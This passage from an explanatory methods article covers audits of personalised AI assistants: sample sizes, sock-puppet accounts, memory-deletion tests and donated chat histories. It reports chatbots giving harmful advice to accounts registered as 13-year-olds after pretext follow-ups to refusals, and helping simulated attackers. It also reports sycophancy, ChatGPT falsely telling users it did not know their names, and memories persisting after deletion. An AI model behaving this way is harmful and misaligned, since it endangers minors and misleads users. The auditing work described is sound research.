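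Nine of the questions asked for five recommendations each, on matters such as haircuts, films, credit cards and restaurants. Two were medical-school questions from a standard knowledge benchmark, and two asked whether an everyday excuse was ethically acceptable. The researchers put the same questions repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API. They also simulated three kinds of user there, by placing one of the following before the question:

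- a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, a public collection of real chats;
- the WildChat conversation most similar to the question;
- a short invented description of a person, such as a retiree with eight grandchildren.

On all nine questions, real users got more varied recommendations than the API gave. This was true of the number of different items, how often the five most popular ones appeared, and entropy, which is highest when the choices spread evenly over many items. For example, when asked about companies the user might like, the API included Tesla in 93 percent of its answers and Patagonia in 91 percent, compared with 35 and 37 percent among real users. On one of the medical questions, real users between them received all four possible answers. The researchers deliberately chose benchmark questions on which the API's answers already varied, so the four benchmark questions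 cannot show how often personalisation changes factual answers in general.

Simulated users with an invented description generally produced the most variety, more even than the real users, while those with a pasted conversation produced less. Wang, Ho and Koyejo consider descriptions a promising substitute for real accounts if researchers can match the distribution of answers as well as its spread. That is hard to do because a description placed directly before a question about haircuts gives the model something to use every time, whereas much of what a real account holds probably has nothing to do with hair.

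They also ran ten simulated users of two kinds, based on either pasted conversations or descriptions, through 514 benchmark questions. GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten plain API runs on 23 percent of the questions with pasted conversations and on 13 percent with descriptions. These figures also need to be compared with a second batch of ten plain runs, which would have produced some new answers too.

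#### What the fall from 93 to 35 percent can mean

Each participant asked each question only once, so the fall in Tesla's share combines the effects of what the assistants knew about their users, the layers of the consumer product that an API call skips, and chance. The repeated API calls show how much answers vary by chance through the API, but not on the website, where Wang, Baumann and colleagues later found that answers to repeated questions agree less often. A different temperature or system prompt on the website could have spread ChatGPT's recommendations over more companies for everybody, including people with empty accounts.

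A second answer from each account would have helped separate luck from differences between users. Let $p_i$ be the probability that account $i$ gets Tesla in its list, with an average of 0.35 across accounts. It could be that $p_i$ is 0.35 for every account and the rest is luck, or that 35 percent of accounts always get Tesla and the others never do. One answer per account can't distinguish these cases. With two, the answers would have agreed about Tesla 54.5 percent of the time in the first case and 100 percent in the second, and a figure in between would have shown how much of the variation came from differences between accounts. A few dozen new accounts on the same website would also have helped, because they share the product's layers but have no history.

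So the study is good evidence that an API test misses much of the variety that users receive. It attributes the difference to personalisation, which must explain some of it, but we can't tell how much from its data.

Asking the assistant isn't a reliable way to tell either. In *Personalization Double Binds*, a second paper based on the same 800 users, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues report that ChatGPT told 97 of the 251 ChatGPT users who had entered their name in the settings that it didn't know their name.

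Several other features of the study limit what can be concluded from its results. Of the 1,606 people who began the survey, half gave up, some because they did not want to log in to a chatbot account, so the sample probably leans towards people less worried about privacy. The survey invited ChatGPT users to fill in their custom instructions, which may have made some accounts more personalized than they were before. The researchers also checked a sample of 50 links to shared conversations. Of the 32 that were usable, four contained earlier conversation, although the instructions called for a new chat.

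Both models have long been superseded, and ChatGPT's memory has changed too. It then relied mainly on a list of saved facts, but has since begun to draw on whole past conversations. No later study seems to have repeated the design on newer models. The closest is *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), whose participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to build a personal website and then discussed the results in an interview. They wrote their own prompts, so differences between their websites combine the effects of their requests and the assistant's memory.

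### Comparing groups instead of individuals

An auditor can answer some questions without repeats. To find out whether men and women get different answers on average, for example, the auditor only has to test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, because chance affects both groups alike.

Wang, Beeghly and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether answers to men and women differed by more than chance. For each question, they counted how often each item appeared in the answers to each group, turned the counts into shares, and calculated the distance between the two sets of shares. Then they randomly shuffled the labels "man" and "woman" among the participants 10,000 times, recalculating the distance each time. The shuffled groups differ only by chance, and their answers contain the same run-to-run variation as the real groups' answers. If the real distance is larger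 than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

Most of the 22 preregistered comparisons by gender or race showed no significant difference. Both assistants recommended different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods in which to buy a house. These differences may have a cause other than gender itself, as in any crowdsourced audit that compares groups of real users.

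Simulated users gave very different results from real ones. When the researchers added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to the request for films, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time. It recommended the film to only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black.

Chance also affects the same paper's results for individual users. The paper measures how much an assistant personalises by the share of its recommendations that fall outside the five most common ones. An assistant that knew nothing about its users would also score above zero, as long as its answers varied. The finding that the assistants mostly personalise more than users want may therefore partly reflect randomness.

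ChatGPT recommended the dating app Grindr, used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, of whom two identified as queer men. The authors call the basis for such inferences unclear, but ChatGPT may not have made any inference. Of the 77 queer ChatGPT users, 14 (18 percent) got an app aimed at queer people. The paper's figures imply that at least 46 of the other 323 users (14 percent) got Grindr. In groups of this size, a gap that small could easily arise by chance.

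### How many accounts does a test need?

Suppose an assistant refuses 10 percent of a set of sensitive questions when they come from ordinary accounts, and an auditor wants to find out whether it refuses 15 percent when the account's history mentions depression. By convention the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The auditor also wants 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of independent answers needed in each group is then

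$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. With $p_1=0.10$ and $p_2=0.15$ this comes to about 683.

The 683 answers have to be independent, but answers from the same account are not, because they share a history, a location and possibly a place in one of the company's A/B tests. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between answers within an account, which is 0 if the account makes no difference and 1 if every answer from an account comes out the same way. With $m$ answers per account, the auditor has to multiply the required number of answers by $1+(m-1)\rho$. At 20 answers per account, a $\rho$ of 0.05 raises the requirement to 1,332 answers per group, which takes 67 accounts. A $\rho$ of 0.2 raises it to 3,278 answers per group, which takes 164 accounts.

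| Answers per account | Accounts per group, $\rho=0.05$ | Accounts per group, $\rho=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 683 | 683 |
| 5 | 164 | 246 |
| 20 | 67 | 164 |
| 100 | 41 | 143 |
| No limit | 35 | 137 |

Asking more questions from each account greatly reduces the number of accounts needed at first, then hardly at all. With $\rho$ at 0.2, going from 20 questions per account to 100 saves only 21 accounts. No number of questions can bring the requirement below 137, because even an auditor who knew exactly how each account behaves would need that many accounts to generalise from.

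Most audits of assistants instead collect many answers from a few accounts. Wang, Baumann and colleagues gathered about 51,000 answers from websites using 11 accounts, five for ChatGPT and three each for Claude and Gemini. That is plenty for comparing a website with an API, which was their aim, but a study of different kinds of users with the same accounts would have had only one or two accounts of each kind. If each account gives 600 answers, as in their check of identical accounts, even a correlation $\rho$ of 0.003 between answers from the same account multiplies the required number of answers by 2.8.

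An auditor who ignores the correlation and treats all the answers as independent will find differences that don't exist. With 20 answers per account and a $\rho$ of 0.2, the test has a false alarm rate of about 37 percent instead of 5. Nobody knows $\rho$ for a new assistant in advance, and it will differ from question to question, so it is worth running a pilot that collects repeated answers for some accounts. Real accounts will probably have a higher $\rho$ than newly opened ones because their histories differ more.

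The same arithmetic helps interpret null results. For each assistant, the 800-user study compared 200 men with 200 women, with one answer per person to each question. With groups of that size, a simple comparison of two percentages would detect a difference between 10 and 20 percent about four times in five, but a difference between 10 and 15 percent only about one time in three. The study's mostly negative results therefore make very large differences between groups unlikely, but it could easily have missed moderate ones.

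### Many comparisons at once

Audits usually test many differences at once, since a dozen questions and a few user traits already produce dozens of comparisons. Even if no real differences exist, about one comparison in 20 will look significant at the 5 percent level. With 22 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 68 percent. The comparison of APIs and websites had 63 pairings of system and benchmark, and with 63 independent comparisons the chance is 96 percent.

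The strictest remedy is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. With 22 comparisons, each p-value then has to be at most 0.23 percent, and the auditor needs nearly twice as many accounts to keep the same power. Both groups of researchers used the milder Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. The auditor sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/M$, and counts the first $k$ differences as findings. Wang, Baumann and colleagues kept 42 of their 63 differences this way, and one would expect about two of those 42 to be false.

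No correction for multiple comparisons works if the auditor counts only some of the comparisons they tried. This is a particular danger with assistants because a written answer has so many features to measure, including its length, tone, warnings and sources. Auditors can fix the number of comparisons to correct for by registering them beforehand, as Wang, Beeghly and colleagues did for their 22.

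### Separating a profile from a history

Once an auditor has shown that an account's contents change the answers, they still need to find out which contents do so. Real accounts combine a profile (stated facts about the user) with a history of conversations, and full and empty accounts differ in both. A factorial design varies the two separately by giving some users neither, some only a profile, some only a history, and some both.

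In a study at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy. They wrote 3,298 messages, each in the voice of an invented persona and designed to get a model to agree with a claim it ought to question. They sent the messages to 14 models under 13 conditions. In some conditions, a one-paragraph profile of either the right persona or a different one came first. In some, the message followed a conversation of about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which was either the persona's own or a series of unrelated questions on mathematics, science and coding. A language model graded the replies and agreed with human graders on about 92 percent of a test set.

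The table gives the change in the rate of unwarranted agreement, in percentage points, compared with sending the message alone:

| | No conversation | Science and maths conversation | Persona's own conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0 | −1.5 | +1.7 |
| Matching profile | +7.0 | +2.4 | +3.5 |
| Effect of adding the profile | 7.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

The unrelated conversation works like a twin account because it gives the model the same amount of text without the personal content. It lowered the rate slightly, so length alone did not cause the rise seen with the persona's own conversation. A profile of the wrong person changed little, so simply having a profile did not cause the 7-point change. But conversations from a different persona also raised the rate, which suggests that personal talk itself makes models somewhat more agreeable.

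The effects also aren't additive. Measured separately, the effects of the profile and the conversation sum to a rise of 8.7 points, but the two together produced a rise of 3.5. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. The effect of the profile alone ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this a stress test and do not offer it as an estimate of what users experience. They pasted in the profiles and conversations themselves instead of relying on a consumer product's memory. To repeat the experiment in such a product, an auditor would need four kinds of account: an empty one, one with a profile in the settings, one with a conversation history, and one with both. The auditor would also need to check the accounts with a history before the test, because the assistant may have saved facts from some of the conversations,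 which would give those accounts a profile too.

This design uses scarce accounts efficiently because every account serves in both comparisons. In the refusal example with a $\rho$ of 0.2, the same 328 accounts could test for a five-point effect of the profile and a five-point effect of the history. Detecting a five-point interaction between the two with the same power would take about four times as many accounts, or roughly 1,300.

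## What can invented accounts reveal about a deployed assistant?

To compare an account that has only a profile with one that has only a history, an auditor needs accounts whose contents they have chosen. Real users can't supply these, so researchers open accounts of their own and fill them. A sock-puppet audit of this kind has five steps:

1. Define the personas. Researchers write down each one's traits and past behaviour, ideally so that the personas differ only in the trait under study.
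2. Build a history. They use each account as its persona would, until the platform has enough to react to.
3. Verify the history. They check that the platform has registered the trait they meant to convey.
4. Put the same test questions to every account, in the same words and at the same time.
5. Compare the answers with those from control accounts, including at least one pair of twins.

A persona can be detailed. Morosini and colleagues gave each of their accounts on X a persona with a gender, an age, a city, a race, a level of education and one of nine political types.

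Verifying that the platform detected a persona matters most when an audit finds no difference between accounts. If an elderly persona gets the same answers as a young one, either the platform ignores age or it never detected the difference in age.

### Building and checking a history

In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) describe what it takes to train and verify a profile. They then use such profiles in two audits for indirect discrimination, in which content follows a protected trait even if the system never uses that trait explicitly. One audit examined the number and content of the housing ads each profile received, and the other compared the order in which major property sites recommended homes. The number and type of ads differed with the profile's race, and the recommendations differed with its gender. The dataset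 that Karahalios (2020) published with the paper covers December 2018 to March 2019 and links every ad and every page of listings to the training behind the profile.

On the open web, researchers can build a profile by browsing. For *Stop Tracking Me Bro! Differential Tracking Of User Demographics On Hyper-partisan Websites* (2020), a team visited the sites most popular with a given age group or gender and counted the cookies, the small files advertisers use to recognise a browser. The count rose steeply over the first two or three sites and then levelled off, so the team treated a persona as established after ten sites. This check shows that advertisers had marked the browser, but not that they had inferred the intended age or gender of its user.

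An assistant's history consists of conversations, and the company's software selects what to save from them. This can make invented accounts awkward to set up. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tried to present two new ChatGPT accounts as users with opposite views on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes. They typed in one-sentence statements of these views ten times, and ChatGPT saved nothing. It began to save information only when they argued for a view at length and answered its follow-up questions.

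The researchers sent eight messages about abortion before ChatGPT saved its first memory for the Democratic persona. It then saved the one-sentence statements on diversity programmes and gun control at the first attempt. For the Republican persona, ChatGPT saved no memory after 11 messages in favour of gun rights, and the researchers moved on to abortion.

The researchers then asked eight questions that did not directly concern the four topics. ChatGPT mentioned "economy" and "local" more often to the Republican persona, and "democracy" and "global" more often to the Democratic one. But politics was not the only difference between the two histories, because one persona had to argue longer than the other, and about different things. ChatGPT also saved the views in its own words, so the researchers did not fully control what the accounts contained. They had no duplicate accounts for each persona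 either, so we don't know how much two Republican accounts would have differed from each other. However, they saw similar effects when they entered the statements directly as custom instructions, which fixes the exact text.

A platform may register a user's trait without using it. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested ten AI browser assistants, which are browser extensions that answer questions about the pages a user visits. They revealed a user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests, then checked whether each assistant had registered these traits and whether its later answers reflected them. In the search part of the test, four assistants registered all five traits and reflected them in later answers. Harpa adapted its answers only within the same context, and Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of registering or using the traits.

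### What five assistants stored

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) used sock puppets to study assistants' memory. They gave details about two invented people to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika, then tried to get the details back.

Each persona had values for 83 attributes, including favourite food, blood type, bankruptcy and drug use. The researchers chose values that were plausible but rare, such as an uncommon chronic illness in a young adult. If the assistant later names that illness, the information almost certainly came from the account, because a guess would rarely be right. This works less well for attributes with few possible values, such as gender.

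The personas then asked the assistants for help with everyday tasks, such as writing an email or planning their finances, and mentioned details about themselves along the way. They did this in about 13 conversations of 10 to 14 turns each and never asked an assistant to remember anything. In a second version, they pasted in documents or emails that happened to contain phrases about remembering things. All the conversations took place on the assistants' websites because the companies' APIs don't include long-term memory. The work took about 400 hours in June and July 2026 and produced roughly 3,800 conversations, most of them used to question the assistants afterwards.

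To find out what the assistants had stored apart from the chats, the researchers deleted the chats and kept the saved memories. They looked at the memory page that some products show their users, asked each assistant in general terms what it remembered, and then asked about every attribute separately. They counted an attribute as stored if it turned up at least once in any of these three ways. The results after ordinary conversations were as follows (percent of the 83 attributes; Replika's total follows from the reported average):

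| Assistant | On the memory page | In answer to a general question | In answer to specific questions | In any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 31.3 | 71.1 | 80.7 |
| Replika | 38.6 | 42.2 | 48.2 | 59.0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 39.8 |
| Gemini | 0 | 16.9 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| Claude | 25.3 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 31.3 |

Claude stored the fewest attributes but stored every financial one, so an assistant that stores few attributes can still store sensitive facts.

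The memory pages left out much of what the products had stored. ChatGPT's page showed about half of it, and Gemini and Copilot showed none. On average, the pages showed 21 percent of the attributes, while the assistants had stored 49 percent, a gap of 28 percentage points. Jarin and colleagues put the gap at about 20 points because they compared the pages only with the results of the specific questions, not with everything they found.

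Auditors who want to verify a persona face the same problem as these users, because no single check is enough. Claude's memory page listed a quarter of the attributes, but its answer when the researchers asked what it remembered included only 6 percent. One Copilot reply stated that it did not have a persona's date of birth, but a later reply to a different kind of request included it. ChatGPT disclosed 71 percent of the attributes at least once in answer to specific questions, but only 35 percent of its individual answers contained the right detail, so an auditor who had asked each question once would have missed many of these attributes.

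An auditor who counts every detail that turns up at least once will count lucky guesses as stored facts, and the total can only rise as the auditor asks more often. The hidden details might have been in a second memory that users can't see, or in deleted chats that the company had not yet removed from its systems. It is unclear which, because both would produce the same answers.

The pasted documents raised the share of facts stored from 39.8 to 65.1 percent for Copilot and from 31.3 to 47 percent for Claude. Gemini's share rose by 11 points and ChatGPT's by 4, while Replika's fell by about 12. Claude stored none of the personas' identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, in ordinary conversation, but stored half of them from the pasted text. Both versions contained the same facts, so the way they reached the assistant must have mattered. The phrases about remembering are the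 likely reason, but the conversations with pasted text were also shorter and presented many facts at once.

In another trial, the researchers gave Gemini access to an email account and used prompts meant to draw out what it had stored. Gemini put 71 percent of the attributes into emails to an outside recipient at least once, although nobody had mentioned them in the current conversation.

### What remained after deletion

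The researchers next deleted the saved memories as well as the chats, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows the percentage of answers to specific questions that still contained the right detail. "Before" means with the chats deleted but the saved memories in place. Replika's "before" figures are again calculated from the averages.

| Assistant | Ordinary conversations: before | After | Pasted text: before | After |
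|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 | 45.5 | 28.3 |
| Replika | about 26 | 13.4 | about 21 | 17.8 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 5.0 |

Jarin and colleagues conclude that deletion substantially reduces what the assistants disclose. That is fair for Gemini and Claude, but after ordinary conversations ChatGPT's disclosure rate fell by only a quarter and Copilot's barely changed.

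Guessing can't explain much of this, because the details ChatGPT still disclosed included a specific bowel disease and the approval of a work visa, and Gemini got nothing right on the same questions. But the study had no control account that had never received any of the details. Asking such an account the same questions would have shown how many answers an assistant gets right by chance.

After deletion, Copilot still disclosed 23.8 percent of the details from ordinary conversations but only 1.9 percent of those from pasted text, which is strange because users have the same delete button in both cases. A deletion that failed or lagged on one or two accounts would produce this pattern, but this can't be checked with only two personas. The companies acknowledge that deletion can take time, and a test after 48 hours can't distinguish a slow deletion from one that never happens. Asking Copilot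 again a month later would help.

### What two personas can and cannot show

A single account can prove that a product is able to do something. If ChatGPT names a rare illness two days after its user deleted everything, then deletion does not always work. A thousand more accounts would show how often this happens. Two personas are therefore a reasonable start for studying how memory works, especially as the researchers could give the same persona to five products and change one setting at a time.

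Two personas can't show whether an assistant treats groups of people differently. Suppose one persona is a gay man, the other is a straight woman, and ChatGPT stores more about the man. The two also differ in dozens of other attributes, any of which could explain the difference. A fair comparison would assign sexual orientation at random to as many accounts as the earlier calculation requires. Repeating each test three times, as the researchers did, doesn't solve this problem because it adds no new personas.

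For the same reason, the 80.7 percent describes only how much of one list of attributes the free version of ChatGPT stored about two invented people in the summer of 2026. It is not an estimate of how much ChatGPT stores about its users in general. The audit also does not show how the stored facts affect other answers. An assistant might store a user's bankruptcy without it affecting any other answer, or it might recommend different credit cards because of it.

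### Accounts registered as teenagers

Some audits need only a simple persona. To test whether an assistant protects children, researchers can open an account with a child's date of birth and ask for something that no child should get. The best-known such test is *Fake Friend* (2025), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit. Its researchers opened three free ChatGPT accounts with a registered age of 13. One persona was depressed, another was fixated on losing weight, and the third had become interested in alcohol and drugs. The researchers put 20 prepared prompts to ChatGPT-4o from each account, taking up to two hours per account. When ChatGPT refused, they gave it a harmless-sounding reason for the request. When it suggested a follow-up that might lead to more harmful material, they accepted. They judged that 45 of the 60 prompts had led to a harmful answer.

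The 53 percent figure in the headlines came from OpenAI's API, not from these accounts. The researchers had also sent the 60 prompts to the API 20 times each, and they classed 638 of the 1,200 answers as harmful. API requests carry no registered age, so the only signs that the user was a teenager were hints in some of the prompts, such as a mention of school or parents. The summary of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) describes the API runs as repeats of the tests with the three personas, so a reader could easily mistake 53 percent for the rate at which ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 13-year-old users.

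The 1,200 answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from only 60 prompts, each asked 20 times. Only 36 of the prompts ever produced a harmful answer through the API, and 638 of the 720 answers to those 36 (89 percent) were harmful. The model therefore answered most prompts harmfully either nearly every time or never, so repeating them added little information. The overall rate of harmful answers depends mainly on which 60 prompts the researchers wrote.

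The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it came with a warning. For the API answers, a second researcher checked the labels and a third helped settle disagreements, but the report does not give the rate of agreement. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the account conversations. According to its story, which PBS carried, ChatGPT typically warned against risky activity but then provided detailed, personalised plans. OpenAI replied that it was still refining how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations.

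The accounts received harmful answers to 45 prompts, compared with 36 through the API, even though the researchers sent each prompt to the API 20 times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that hidden instructions on the website may make ChatGPT more compliant. That is possible, but two other differences could also explain the gap. The accounts' prompts came in the middle of a longer conversation, and the researchers could try again after a refusal.

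None of this shows whether the registered age affected ChatGPT's answers, because the researchers opened no matching accounts for adults. Their main point didn't require any, because if a 13-year-old should never receive such an answer, even one is a failure, whatever adults receive. But three more accounts with an adult's date of birth and the same prompts would have been an easy way to start testing whether age made a difference.

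The following winter, the organisation worked with CNN to test how more products handled violence. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys on ten products in November and December 2025. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* adds that the accounts were for users in the United States and Ireland, and that 18 scenarios produced 720 answers. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, eight of the ten products assisted the supposed attacker in more than half of their answers, with Perplexity at 100 percent and Meta AI at 97. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not, and Claude actively discouraged the user in 76 percent of its answers.

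If the answers were divided equally among the products, each gave 72. That is plenty to distinguish Claude from Perplexity, but Perplexity and Meta AI differ by only about two answers. The prompts also contained clues about the user, including racist remarks and the vocabulary of incels (men who blame women for their lack of a partner). The products may have been responding to those clues, to the registered age or to the request itself. As in the earlier test, an auditor would need matching adult accounts to measure the effect of the registered age.

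### A sock puppet has to write

Researchers can build a sock puppet's history on a social network by clicking, but on an assistant they have to write messages, so writing style becomes part of the history. If a persona is 70 years old but types like a student, the assistant receives conflicting signals. If the researchers match the style to the age, a difference in the answers may come from the style rather than the age, even when every account sends the same test question.

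Jarin and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to write their personas' conversations, and added typing errors, abbreviations and unfinished sentences to some of the messages. This imitates the look of real messages fairly well. Asking a model to write as a member of some group is riskier, because it may produce a stereotype. The audit would then measure how the assistant responds to another model's stereotype of, say, a retired farmer.

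An auditor can separate the effect of facts from the effect of style by writing each of two sets of facts in two styles. This is the same factorial design that separates the effect of a profile from that of a history.

The assistant's replies also make it hard to keep histories alike. o3-mini wrote both sides of the conversations in advance, so the personas' later messages may have fitted poorly with what the real products answered. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu instead responded to whatever ChatGPT asked. This is more realistic than a fixed script, but it gave their two accounts different conversations, which makes the comparison less clean. Conversations run by AI agents would diverge too.

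Invented histories are also short and unusually dense. The personas in *FORGETMENOT* disclosed 83 facts in about 13 conversations, or more than six per conversation, including passport and bank details. Someone who has used an assistant for years has probably left a much messier record, with abandoned hobbies, questions asked for relatives, work for colleagues and facts that are no longer true. The assistant has to choose what to store and retrieve from that record, and 13 conversations hardly test that choice. It's hard to say which way this biases the results. Dense disclosure may make an assistant store a larger share of the facts than usual, but real users also mention the same things repeatedly over the years.

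Rare values let an auditor prove where a fact came from, but they also make an invented account less realistic, because no actual user has an uncommon value for nearly everything. An assistant might store an unusual illness because it is unusual. An auditor could check for this by mixing common and rare values, though a correct answer about a common value would be weaker proof of where the fact came from.

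Age estimation complicates tests with teenage accounts. In 2025, ChatGPT accepted whatever date of birth a new user entered. If a company also estimates age from how people write, an adult researcher posing as a 13-year-old may not pass for one. If the account then gets the answers an adult would get, the company may have failed to protect children, or its software may have correctly classified the researcher as an adult.

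### Which products get tested

Jarin and colleagues began with nine products and finished with five. Meta AI and Perplexity offered long-term memory in early 2026 but dropped it during the study. The free version of Mistral's Le Chat allowed only about 25 messages a day, so one account would have needed at least eight months to complete that product's share of the work. Bot detection on xAI's Grok prevented reliable automated use. For the remaining five, a person had to log in to each account and complete the security checks before the software could start.

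The results therefore cover only the products that could be tested. A company that blocks automated accounts may only want to keep out spam, but it also blocks this kind of audit. Le Chat's daily limit excluded it from the tests, which removed the only product in the researchers' overview whose long-term memory was off by default. The study also used only free accounts, and paying users may get other models and larger memories.

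Small tests can cover products that large ones can't. The test on violence covered Meta AI and Perplexity, and a few people could collect its 72 answers per product by hand. They could not type the tens of thousands of messages behind *FORGETMENOT*, so the products with the strictest limits are likely to get the shallowest audits. A detection system could also distort the results without blocking an account. A company that suspects a program is running an account might switch off memory or route the requests to a cheaper model, and the answers would look normal to the auditor.

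## What can donated chat histories show?

Real accounts have the long, messy histories that sock-puppet accounts lack. In a data donation study, researchers examine what donors asked the assistant and how it answered, without sending it any questions of their own.

### From the account to the researcher

The legal basis for data donation in Europe is Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. Donors can use the product's own download function. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, a user can request an export in ChatGPT's settings or through a privacy portal. The export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. Users of Business and Enterprise accounts can't export from the settings, so donated histories probably contain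 little of what people do on their employers' accounts. OpenAI also warns that an export can't restore deleted chats, so donated histories lack any that the user deleted earlier.

Donors can remove more before they upload the file. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) gave Character.AI users a browser extension for reviewing their logs and blacking out passages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, after a script on each donor's computer had removed names and email addresses. In *GPTFootprint* (2025), participants ran a small program that counted the queries in their export and reported only the totals. Totals protect donors very well but can't be used to study the assistant's answers.

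The method is only a few years old. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 students at an American university donated their full histories for $10 each, the first of them in October 2023. Later projects have recruited more people and sometimes offer them something besides money. The tool built for *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) accepts histories from ChatGPT or Claude and shows donors an analysis of their own use.

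The right of access may become narrower. Under the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a company may refuse a request made solely to claim compensation afterwards. This doesn't affect donation, but a pending change to the GDPR might. According to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026), companies could refuse, delay or charge for requests that do not relate exclusively to data protection, and these might include requests made to help researchers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the EU's data protection authorities want the rule to depend on whether the requester has an abusive intention. According to a Council of the EU document, EU leaders called in March 2026 for agreement by the end of the year. Donors outside Europe already rely on other laws or on the company's willingness to offer a download.

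### What the file contains

Besides the text of the chats, a ChatGPT export includes the times of the conversations and the names of the models that answered, according to *ChatGPT Export Format*, the documentation for a program that converts these files. If a user edited an earlier message, the conversation splits into branches. Other files contain thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, uploaded documents, generated images, account settings, and a profile with the user's email address and year of birth.

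Several things that an auditor would want are missing:

| Not in the export | What an auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The hidden instructions in force at the time | Whether answers changed because of a new model or new instructions |
| The user's group in the company's A/B tests | Whether two donors had different versions of the product by chance |
| The filters' decisions | Whether the model declined to answer or a filter blocked it |
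| The answer another user would have received | Whether it mattered who was asking |

A company could add the first three to its exports. The fourth doesn't exist anywhere, because the assistant never produced it.

### Three hundred histories

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind. The researchers recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific and named the dataset InVivoGPT. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They received $5 for their conversations, $2 for completing a survey and up to $5 for further files. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France and Spain. Their histories run from December 2022 to January 2026 and contain about 138,000 conversations with 825,000 turns, each made up of a user's message and ChatGPT's answer.

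The researchers had GPT-4o label this material. One label recorded steering, which they define as ChatGPT ending an answer with a follow-up question or a request for more information. Steering succeeds if the user's next message follows the suggestion. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3 percent of turns and ignored one in 24.6 percent. ChatGPT made no suggestion in the remaining 57.1 percent.

To check the labels, two researchers annotated 50 conversations by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's steering labels matched the human labels 75 percent of the time. The two researchers agreed with each other considerably more than that, although the paper describes the two levels of agreement as close. Their score of 83 percent is Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, whereas the 75 percent does not.

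Karnam and colleagues found that users followed at least one suggestion in about 11 percent of conversations before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and in almost 50 percent afterwards. The paper's introduction gives these figures as shares of conversations, but the results section discusses them alongside a chart of turns. Conversations seem the more likely unit, because 30 percent of all conversations in the dataset contained a followed suggestion.

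#### Did the new model cause the rise?

Karnam and colleagues suggest that newer models are changing how conversations go. The changes did coincide with newer models, but people also began using ChatGPT differently. Conversations with GPT-4o were about half as likely as those with GPT-3.5 to concern programming and nearly three times as likely to involve roleplay. More donors also began to treat ChatGPT as a companion. Donors followed at least one suggestion in 42 percent of companion conversations, compared with 34 percent of those in which ChatGPT served as an assistant and 25 percent of those in which it served as an adviser.

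A shift between these three roles can't explain the whole rise. If the rate within each role had stayed constant, the overall rate would have stayed between 25 and 42 percent, whatever the mix. The rate must also have changed within at least one role, although the cause could still be a change in topics or in users' habits.

Conversation length is a more serious problem. A conversation counts if it contains even one followed suggestion, so longer ones have more chances to count. If users follow suggestions at a constant 6 percent of opportunities, 12 percent of conversations with two opportunities will count, but 46 percent of those with ten will. Karnam and colleagues found that conversations with steering became longer after GPT-4o, and they read this as a sign that steering keeps people talking. The link could partly run the other way, because longer conversations have more room for steering.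 But the share of turns in which users follow a suggestion also rose, and longer conversations would not explain that.

All the donors were also using ChatGPT when the researchers recruited them in 2025 or later. The early records therefore come only from people who kept using it, while the later ones include people who joined after 2023.

The language of ChatGPT's messages is better evidence of a change in the product. Starting in mid-2024, the share of its messages in which it presented itself as human-like, for instance by claiming to be glad about something, rose from 30 to about 60 percent. The rate at which users addressed it like a person stayed between 20 and 30 percent. ChatGPT's human-like language was also about equally common across topics, so the move from programming to roleplay probably didn't cause much of the increase.

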